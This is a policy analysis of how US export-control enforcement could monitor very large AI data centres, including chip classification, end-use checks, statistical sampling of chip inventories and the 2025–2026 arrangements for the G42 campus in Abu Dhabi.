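# Monitoring very large AI data centres under export controls

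## How export compliance works for AI chips

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS justifies the chip controls mainly by the risk that China and other countries under arms embargoes will use the chips for weapons and military intelligence.

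Most of these chips end up in data centres. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts and hold hundreds of thousands of chips, which their operators rent out to many customers. Monitoring such a site means checking, long after the chips have cleared customs, whether the operator still complies with the terms on which the US government allowed their export. BIS does this with procedures developed for single shipments.

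### Classifying the chip

An exporter first works out which entry on the US control list describes the product. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. For a chip the test rests mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which the EAR define as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. One such step (multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total) counts as two operations, hence the 2. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

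TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest part of 3A090. Weaker chips can fall there too if they pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to sell in China under these limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it anyway in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

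Adding up the TPP of every chip gives a total for a whole site. Analysts more often give this total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. Builders measure sites in racks (cabinets of servers) and in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of power. The table converts between these units, using Nvidia's published figures for H100 servers and for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips. Power here means IT power, the share of a site's electricity that reaches the computers.

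| Equipment | IT power | H100-equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, with its share of the server | about 1.3 kW | 1 | 15,800 |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | about 120 kW | about 180 | 2.9 million |
| A hall of H100 servers | 10 MW | about 7,800 | 120 million |
| A hall of NVL72 racks | 10 MW | about 15,000 | 240 million |
| A campus of NVL72 racks | 1 GW | about 1.5 million | 24 billion |

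One of the two 10 MW halls has nearly twice the computing power of the other, so a figure in megawatts is only a rough guide to computing power unless the type of chip is also given.

### The buyer, the licence and the records

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's classification, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's purpose. Exporters need a licence to ship 3A090 chips to China, other arms-embargoed countries, and a further group of countries that includes much of the Middle East. They also need one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the data centre is, so the rule covers a Chinese firm taking delivery in Malaysia.

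In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed computing power among countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Some legal guides, including Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, treat the rule as gone. But Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) points out that it had still not been rescinded in February 2026. A later administration could therefore still enforce it.

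Next, the exporter screens the buyer against government lists, most importantly the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. Greenberg Traurig advises also screening the buyer's parent companies and ultimate owners. The exporter also obtains an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the chips and for what. This statement is weak evidence on its own because the buyer writes it. Morgan Lewis warns that a signed statement does not outweigh other signs of a violation, and that customers in China may be legally unable to acknowledge that US export controls bind them.

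If an export needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications, for all kinds of goods, in an average of 62 days. It can attach conditions to a licence, and these now apply well after delivery. In January 2026 it began to review case by case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is closely related to the H100. Licensees for these sales must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026). Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance with these terms once the chips are in China.

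The exporter then keeps the records for five years. If BIS later asks about the sale, they are often the only account of what the exporter knew at the time.

### What counts as knowing

A company that ships a controlled chip without the required licence breaks the rules regardless of what it believed. Other prohibitions, including those on weapons and military-intelligence uses, apply only if the company had "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly to include actual knowledge, "reason to know", and awareness of a high probability that something is so. A seller who sees a warning sign and ships without looking into it may therefore count as having known.

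BIS has recently begun to use the full definition. In July 2025 it imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for selling chip-design tools to Chinese parties on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis puts the whole settlement, including a parallel guilty plea, at $140 million and calls it the first of its kind to rest on reason to know and high probability. But in June 2026 the firm still considered these standards "relatively untested" in export enforcement (*Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny*, 2026).

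In May 2025 BIS published a list of warning signs, or "red flags", specific to AI chips. Those that concern data centres include a customer that does not give the installation address, a site that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered, and a company that rents out computing power but cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also told exporters to examine more closely any data centre able to run 10 MW or more of advanced chips, because a site of that size could train AI models for parties in countries of concern. By the table above, 10 MW is enough to run roughly 8,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents, and a gigawatt campus is 100 times the threshold.

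The duty extends beyond the seller. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may finance, store, use or service an item if they know that someone has violated, or is about to violate, the export rules in connection with it. Greenberg Traurig describes the controls as applying to the hardware "in perpetuity", and warns that an operator who merely houses a tenant's servers can be liable.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026) told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony as head of BIS enforcement, that this was too little to deter violations. He compared it with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that US arms-export law allows. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

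### How BIS checks after shipment

The bureau's main tool is the end-use check, a visit by US officials to the foreign buyer, usually after the goods have arrived. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check. Officials arrange the visit with the embassy and the host government. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then goes to the site, looks for the goods, asks how the buyer uses them and collects evidence. The specialist records the result and a supervisor approves one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable (signs of diversion or misuse) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check).

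Unverified results are common. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the combined rate of unfavourable and unverified results, almost 20%, as proof that its checks work. The rate does show that specialists can pick suspicious targets, but most of those results were unverified, meaning the officer could not rule out a violation but had not established one.

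BIS's access to companies abroad depends on the host government. Kurland (2024), testifying to the Senate for BIS, described a policy that gives the government 60 days to allow a requested check. If the check hasn't been allowed by then, BIS may add the company to its Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of later shipments. BIS added 31 parties in China to the list in 2023.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, of which 1,786 came after shipment. Export control officers carried out about 88% of the checks. There were only 11 of these officers as of 2025, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), or 12 according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each officer therefore handled roughly 140 checks in a year, across all controlled goods, which is too many to allow spending weeks inside one campus.

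Coverage is thinner for China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks against 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. BIS had objected to this kind of comparison in the Russia audit, and the objection has some merit, because most US exports, such as soybeans, fall outside its jurisdiction and don't need inspection. The 2026 audit also found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open for months or years and had never carried out 23 of those 99, which its managers learned from the audit.

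Trade data should help officers choose where to go, but the specialists sift through millions of records by hand, using search filters and spreadsheets. The inspector general found that one specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and that most did not indicate whether they used the bureau's targeting guide.

Other leads come from informants and from companies that report themselves. A proposal before Congress in June 2026 would have created a reward programme for export-control whistleblowers. Companies that disclose their own violations already receive leniency. Exyte, for example, had failed to prevent transfers to Entity List companies and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum penalty was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS’s 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape*.

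The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Enforcement's share would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Kessler (2026), the head of the bureau, gave those figures in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, and said the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". Congress may provide somewhat less. The Senate's spending bill includes $414.2 million for BIS, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the bill was still a committee draft on 12 November 2026.

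### Location, user and use

A check on exported chips can try to establish where they are, who uses them, and what for. Avellar (2026) calls these end-location, end-user and end-use in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Establishing one does little to establish the others. Chips can be in the hall named on the licence while a barred company rents them remotely from another country, and a customer who has passed every screening can still use them for a forbidden project.

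An officer on site can check the chips' location more easily than their users or use, by counting racks and comparing serial numbers with the shipping papers, though Avellar considers inspections too costly for routine use. To identify users, exporters search corporate records for hidden owners before the sale, but this screens the purchaser only once and does not cover later customers. To check use, an exporter can compare the buyer's declared purpose with its known line of business, but nobody can tell what a running server computes by looking at it.

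Avellar writes that BIS, the exporting company or independent auditors accredited by BIS could do the checking. No accreditation system exists yet. She expects BIS to be short of resources even with $450 million, so she favours methods in which private companies do much of the work.

More money would also not change what BIS inspects. Its end-use checks cover what the inspector general calls "individual export transactions", each with one consignment, one buyer and one declared purpose. That suits a machine tool, which a factory installs and then uses in much the same way for years. A large data centre receives thousands of racks from several suppliers over many months, and replaces them as better chips appear. Its customers change from week to week, and a customer can switch from answering users' requests to training a new model without any change to the hardware. An officer who visits in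 March to verify a January shipment can correctly give a favourable rating that is out of date by June.

The law now partly addresses this problem. General Prohibition 10 applies to the chips throughout their life, and the H200 conditions cover remote users. BIS can also approve a whole site in advance, and a US rule of November 2026 deals with computing power rented to Chinese companies. Information is harder to get than legal authority. Tang and Tran observe that rented computing can in principle be easier to trace than a physical export, because cloud providers already meter each customer's usage for billing and can cut off access at once. But the provider holds those records, and an officer checking that a shipment arrived has no routine reason to see them.

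## The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 GW, 500 times the size at which BIS tells exporters to look more closely at a site. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, is building the campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it will cover 10 square miles and G42 will run it with several US companies. The two governments reserved its computing power for approved cloud providers and for US "hyperscalers", the few companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run cloud data centres worldwide. At full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according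 to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which will cost about $30 billion. OpenAI is its main tenant and will help operate it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners.

By 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings that will house the first 200 MW, or 4% of the planned capacity, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers were starting to commission the buildings, which involves testing the power and cooling before normal operation, and Khazna was preparing the next phase.

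Much of the campus beyond the first phase may be built elsewhere in the UAE. Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states after the US and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the project who expect the first phase to go ahead with added protection and the remainder to become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering putting some of it underground or inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

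Dispersal would make inspection harder. An inspector would have to visit several sites, and a rack that G42 moved legitimately from one to another would appear to be missing until both sites updated their records. Satellites would also show less of a hall inside a mountain.

### From power to chips and racks

None of the announcements gives the number of chips the campus will hold, but its power gives a rough figure. Press estimates put 5 GW at about 2.5 million advanced Nvidia chips:

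5,000,000 kW ÷ 2,500,000 chips = 2 kW per chip

At 2 kW each, the 1 GW of Stargate UAE would supply about 500,000 chips, and the first 200 MW about 100,000.

The 2 kW per chip covers much more than the chip itself. A GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kW for 72 chips, or about 1.67 kW per chip, including the rack's processors and network equipment. The remaining 0.33 kW is a reasonable allowance for cooling and electrical losses.

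Other estimates fall on either side. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sent researchers to the UAE in late 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* equates a planned 100 MW data centre there with 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, or 1.7 to 2 kW per chip. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would use about 100 MW, or 2.9 kW per chip. At that rate, the 1 GW Stargate UAE would hold 350,000 chips. It could hold 600,000 if the 1 GW refers to IT power alone.

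Those two figures differ by 250,000 chips, half of the central estimate. An inspector who knows only a site's power draw can therefore tell whether it is roughly full, but cannot detect that 1% of the chips are missing.

Dividing by 72 gives the number of racks: about 6,900 for 1 GW. Each chip in an NVL72 rack has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the same gigawatt comes to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. (The campus of NVL72 racks in the earlier table reached 1.5 million because its gigawatt was all IT power.)

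### What grows with power capacity

A campus with more power has more chips to account for, and they arrive over several years. The US-UAE agreement reportedly lets the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Middle East AI News, *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*). If each chip draws 2 kW, a year's imports would use 1 GW, so filling the full campus would take about five years.

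About 19 new racks would also arrive every day. Someone would have to match each one with the seller's shipping list, record where it went and investigate any discrepancy. If the operator updates its inventory once a month, the inventory could be wrong about up to 580 racks holding 42,000 chips, either because they are on site but not yet listed or because they are listed but still in a warehouse. An inspector who arrived at the end of the month would find thousands of discrepancies with innocent explanations.

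Counting the racks already in place is a smaller job than it sounds. Suppose one person takes 15 minutes to find a rack, read its label and check it against the list. The first 200 MW would take that person about 350 hours, or nine working weeks. Stargate UAE would take 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and the full 5 GW would take more than four years. A team of ten could check the whole campus in about five months, but it would need nearly all of BIS's export control officers.

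### What grows with compute density

Chip makers keep packing more computing power into each rack, which helps inspectors by leaving them fewer racks to check. A typical rack of H100 servers holds 32 chips, so G42 would need about 39,000 such racks to reach Stargate UAE's 1.25 million H100-equivalents, compared with 6,900 of the newer type. In 2025 Nvidia announced a future rack that would draw about 600 kW. A gigawatt could power fewer than 1,700 of these racks.

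The drawback is that each rack matters more. The chips in an NVL72 rack sit in trays of four, which technicians can slide out for repair. An inspector who counts racks through the glass door could therefore miss the loss of a tray, which holds the equivalent of ten H100s.

Inspecting the chips visually is awkward because they sit under metal plates that carry cooling liquid. A technician has to shut down a tray and pull it out to expose them, and operators won't want to do this often because it interrupts the customer's work. Software can read each chip's serial number in seconds without removing the tray, but the operator controls the computer that reports it. An inspector therefore needs cryptography to confirm that the reply came from the chip, of the kind used in signal-timing checks on location.

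### What grows with operational complexity

Several companies will build, run and use the Abu Dhabi campus. Khazna constructs the buildings, G42 leads the project, and OpenAI and the other US partners help to run it. Tenants rent the chips and may have customers of their own. The chip maker knows what it shipped, the building's operator knows how much power each hall draws, and the cloud provider knows who is paying. Only the tenant is sure to know what the chips are computing. An inspector who wants all this information has to get records from each of these companies, under different contracts and perhaps two countries' laws.

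Repairs also make the inventory harder to check. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that 5% of the chips in a 1 GW site fail each year and that each takes 30 days to replace. Technicians would remove 25,000 chips a year, or nearly 70 a day, and about 2,000 chips, or 0.4% of the site's total, would be away from their racks at any moment. A thief who took 500 chips and recorded them as faulty would raise the number away from their racks by a quarter, and nobody would notice the theft from that number alone.

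An operator needs to keep spare working chips that no rack is using, so an inspector needs access to the storeroom and the repair contractor's records, and proof of what happened to every scrapped chip. The operator will also replace the whole fleet, perhaps every four or five years. This will eventually put hundreds of thousands of used but still powerful chips on the market, and the original delivery papers do not record where those chips go.

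### How many chips an inspector has to check

Nobody needs to examine all 500,000 chips to find out whether many are missing. An inspector can choose some at random from the inventory and ask to see them. If 1% are missing, each choice has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that *n* choices all land on chips that are present is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% sure of finding at least one gap, the inspector needs that chance to drop to 5%. For a missing share *p*:

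(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

With 1% missing, *n* is 299. With 0.1% missing, it is 2,995.

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the site. A sample of about 300 is enough for 100,000 chips or for 2.5 million, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. At ten minutes a chip, one person could check 300 chips in 50 hours, or 3,000 in about 500 hours.

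However, a fixed percentage of a larger site is a larger number of chips. One per cent of Stargate UAE is 5,000 chips, which draw 10 MW, enough to reach BIS's threshold for closer scrutiny. An inspector who cares about the same 500 missing chips at every site has to take a bigger sample as the site grows, because those 500 make up a smaller share of the total:

| | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
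| Chips, at 2 kW each | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| Racks of 72 chips | 1,400 | 6,900 | 35,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1.25 million | 6.25 million |
| Hours to check every rack label | 350 | 1,700 | 8,700 |
| Sample needed if 1% are missing | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Sample needed if 500 chips are missing | 598 | 2,995 | about 15,000 |

The calculation assumes that the inventory is accurate. If someone diverted a shipment on the way to Abu Dhabi and G42 never entered it on the list, every chip on the list would still be present and the inspector would find nothing wrong. The list therefore has to come from the companies that sold the chips, or at least match their records.

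It also assumes that the inspector can choose any chip at random in any hall, including halls where a tenant considers its equipment secret, and see it before anyone can bring in a substitute. The sample must also be spread across many racks. Checking every chip in four racks would cover 288 chips, nearly the required number, but if the missing 1% were removed as whole racks, this method would have only a 4% chance of finding a gap.

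Some chips will be missing even if the operator is honest, because they are away for repair. With 0.4% away, an inspector who sampled 3,000 chips would find about 12 missing and would have to trace each one through the repair records. The sampling takes weeks, and the tracing could easily take longer.

The work of counting racks and recording deliveries and repairs grows in proportion to the size of the site, but the sample needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips stays the same size. Reviewing an operator's security rules takes about as long for ten halls as for one, if the operator runs them all the same way. The number of customer checks depends on the number of customers. If OpenAI rented all of Stargate UAE, the site would need fewer checks than a 10 MW data centre with 200 tenants.

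### Counting racks and renting chips

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued in June 2025 that critics of the Gulf deals had exaggerated the danger of smuggling. He said the chips come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so nobody carries them away in a briefcase, and an inspector can visit the data centre and count them. He also thought that strict controls harmed diplomatic relations, and asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National, 2025).

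He is largely right about the racks. The count takes weeks or months, which is expensive for BIS, but the cost is trivial compared with a $30 billion construction budget. Missing trays and false repair records complicate the count, but random samples can deal with the missing trays, and careful bookkeeping can deal with many of the false records. Anyone who wanted to steal 5,000 chips from a guarded campus would have to remove about 70 racks without any of the American partners noticing.

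But a rack count cannot detect diversion by remote access, because the chips stay in place. The CSIS researchers also raise this risk. Suppose a Chinese company set up a subsidiary in a third country, hid the connection and rented 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for three months. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice the usual estimate for training GPT-4.

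Stealing a chip does more lasting damage than renting one, because a thief can use it for years, while a cloud provider can quickly cut off a tenant. But theft on this scale requires trucks and accomplices, whereas a renter needs only a plausible company name and a bank account. At a well-guarded site with American partners, misuse through renting seems more likely than theft, and counting racks can't detect it.

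The risk also varies across the campus. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to keep strangers off the chips it uses for its own models. G42's share, a fifth of the reported quota or 100,000 chips a year, is more exposed because G42 rents out computing power through its cloud subsidiary, Core42. G42 showed the CSIS researchers documents in which it promised rigorous know-your-customer checks, with special attention to anyone training frontier models. But a G42 executive also told them that compliance had made its prices too high and was driving customers to competitors with looser rules.

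### What the two governments agreed

American concern about G42 predates the campus. The company once held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly provided technology to Huawei that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 has since sold its Chinese investments and removed Chinese equipment from its data centres. Microsoft staff told the CSIS researchers that they had watched workers remove the Huawei hardware. The researchers were less impressed by the sale of the investments, which reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees.

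The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, agreed in May 2025, commits the two governments to a 1 GW data centre within a planned 5 GW cluster, which would meet "robust US security standards". The published text is four paragraphs long and doesn't name the standards. It calls for a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the agreement. According to Middle East AI News, the group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the agreement.

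Two weeks after the announcement, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that Emirati organisations receiving controlled US technology would keep it in a "Regulated Technology Environment" with physical and digital security rules. The rules would involve regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

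In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the first large sale of chips to G42, equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a Blackwell model. It gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor compliance continuously. The statement did not list the requirements, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether G42 was meeting them.

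At 2 kW each, 35,000 chips need 70 MW, about a third of the campus's first 200 MW. They are 7% of the chips in Stargate UAE. The approval therefore covered a small first batch, and under a licensing system G42 would have had to apply to BIS again for each later large order. Each application would have given BIS a chance to check how G42 had treated the previous batch.

### G42's monitoring system

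The Regulated Technology Environment is a secure zone within G42's data centres. G42 lists controls on who can enter the halls and log in to the machines, background checks on staff, continuous monitoring and logs, and measures to keep controlled equipment separate from other systems. It bases them on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports* says G42 built the environment and secured approval for it under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

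These measures mostly protect chips and data from intruders. They also help with export compliance, since the same logs could show who used which machine, but the operator of a well-protected data centre can still rent chips to a customer the export rules prohibit.

In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a "common operating picture", a continuously updated view of where each controlled chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorised. An end-use check records the position on only one day. If the new system worked, regulators would see a missing chip or a move between sites when it happened, instead of having to reconstruct months of deliveries and repairs from paperwork.

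G42 also proposed to track the use of its clusters cryptographically by counting "tokens", the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads or writes. The announcement does not explain how the tracking would work. Each machine could plausibly sign a record of the tokens it processed and for whom, so that nobody could alter the record later without detection. The records would show how much work the chips did for each account but not who was behind it, and an operator could leave a machine out of the system unless someone independent compared the records with the chips' total capacity. Independent measurement of workloads faces the same difficulty.

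In its account of the March 2026 meeting, the US State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its US partners were only "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

| Measure | Announced | Status | Evidence from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls, staff screening and logs | By May 2025 | Running, according to the State Department | CSIS visited an earlier G42 site in 2024 but could not judge how well its controls worked |
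| Regular audits and third-party validation | May 2025 | Unclear | No public results |
| Continuous view of each chip's location and use | February 2026 | Under exploration in March 2026 | None |
| Cryptographic tracking of use | February 2026 | Stated intention | None |

The last column rests on little evidence. The CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 ran with Microsoft and read G42's list of security controls, which included more than 100 from the NIST catalogue. They found no evidence against the companies' claim that security matched normal US commercial practice. But they wrote that cybersecurity often depends on technical details they had not seen, and they doubted that commercial standards would be enough against state spies. They visited about two years before Khazna finished the first buildings on the new campus.

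The public evidence that G42's system works comes from G42 itself and from two governments with a large stake in the project's success. Governments may know much more than they have made public. BIS could have inspected the system thoroughly and kept the results confidential, as it usually does with companies' licence files.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed the arrangement by allowing G42 and Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register). It gave the same access, with no expiry date, to UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically.

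After the change, BIS still requires a licence for AI chips going to the UAE unless it has approved the recipient by name. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* disputes press coverage that described the change as the end of licensing for the country. An Emirati company that isn't on the approved list has to apply for a licence or ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, which is about half the average wait for an ordinary licence.

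The companies on the list still face several checks. The final recipient and every end user must have approval, so G42 cannot pass its chips to an unapproved Emirati firm. The EAR's separate bans on certain uses and users, including weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List, still apply. Exporters must keep their records, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to continue screening buyers and uses in full. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who can still make site visits.

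The condition about end users probably doesn't cover G42's cloud customers. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a customer who rents a chip over a network never receives it. The separate rule of November 2026 on computing power rented to Chinese companies covered part of this gap.

The main loss is the conditions that BIS attached to individual licences. According to Leber and colleagues, these included security requirements on earlier shipments and limits on remote access from China. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 when the rule took effect, so nearly all of the chips for the campus will arrive without such conditions. The new rule also sets no limit on the number of chips. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, which saves some paperwork but means BIS can no longer use these applications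 to ask questions before the goods leave.

The approval also applies to the companies rather than the campus. In the list of approved recipients, the address column for G42 and Core42 is marked "reserved". If G42 does spread its data centres around the country, the rule does not require BIS to approve each new location. US standards for approving whole sites in advance instead tie approval to the building.

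BIS defends the rule mainly by pointing to the US alliance with the UAE. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also says that the UAE has a serious export control system of its own and that American and Emirati officials work closely to stop smugglers from exploiting the country's ports. The CSIS report gives another argument for easing the controls. It cites officials and Microsoft executives who said Huawei was using the slow pace of US approvals to win back Emirati customers. If the UAE bought Chinese systems instead, Washington would have no say over how anyone used them.

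Leber and colleagues reply that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return and offered no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. They expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. They also warn that the US government now has less information and less legal authority to protect the AI models that American companies will run in the Gulf.

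Senator Elizabeth Warren has objected on different grounds, questioning why the administration relaxed the controls. BIS added a sentence to its export rule promising to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks. Her complaint does not settle whether the remaining controls are adequate.

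The critics have the better case on monitoring. BIS may have sound reasons for trusting the UAE, but nobody can learn from that trust who is renting a particular group of chips, and the licence conditions were the clearest legal means of finding out. G42 can keep its Regulated Technology Environment running and build the tracking system it announced, but it has less reason to than in February, when its next shipment depended on BIS's approval. A G42 executive had already complained about the cost.

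The expiry date restores some of that pressure. The rule gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", which it does not define. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would bring the company more firmly under US jurisdiction. If the two companies miss the deadline, they must apply to stay on the list, and BIS will consider their compliance record. BIS could make the location and use tracking a condition of renewal. The campus may have its first 200 MW in service by then.

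## Approving a whole site in advance

At the end of September 2024, before the UAE list of approved companies, BIS announced the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme to approve individual data centres. Officials would vet a data centre once, and exporters could then send it chips without applying for a licence each time.

BIS had run a similar programme for China and India since at least 2007, mostly for companies in the semiconductor industry. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered data centres in any country where AI chips need a licence, except countries under US arms embargoes. It could save a large site a lot of paperwork. Suppliers would need 15 licences to send Stargate UAE its 500,000 chips in batches of 35,000, the size of G42's first approval, whereas the site would need only one approval under the VEU scheme.

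The approval applies to specific addresses. The operator can use the chips only at its own approved facility, and can move them within the country only to another site that BIS has approved for the same company.

### What an applicant has to show

The data centre or its supplier applies to a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The application lists every address, the controlled equipment the site needs and why it needs it. It also includes a "technology control plan" with the computing power each intended use requires, which gives officials a baseline for checking later reports. If an operator expects weather forecasting to take 5% of its chips and later reports 40%, officials can ask why.

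The applicant then explains who can reach the chips, in person or over the network. Its application covers guards, round-the-clock monitoring and rules on which employees may enter the halls, as well as a cybersecurity plan, activity logs and a procedure for reporting computer break-ins. The applicant also describes how it vets its staff, how it has laid out its network and which companies provide network services. A cloud provider has to explain how it sets up a new tenant's account and confirms who is logging in.

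The applicant must have a supply-chain plan that keeps Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data centre. This mainly guards against espionage, but it also forces a company like G42 to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The applicant must also disclose its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or organisations on US blacklists.

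The customer list is probably the most useful item for export control. Applicants have to name their current and potential customers unless the law forbids it. An ordinary end-use statement comes from the buyer of the chips, so BIS may never learn from it who rents the chips.

A company cannot complete the process alone. The committee considers whether the host government has given the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology, and how good that country's export controls are. The host government has to discuss the assurances with the Commerce and State departments, so a well-run data centre could be denied approval because of a dispute between the two countries.

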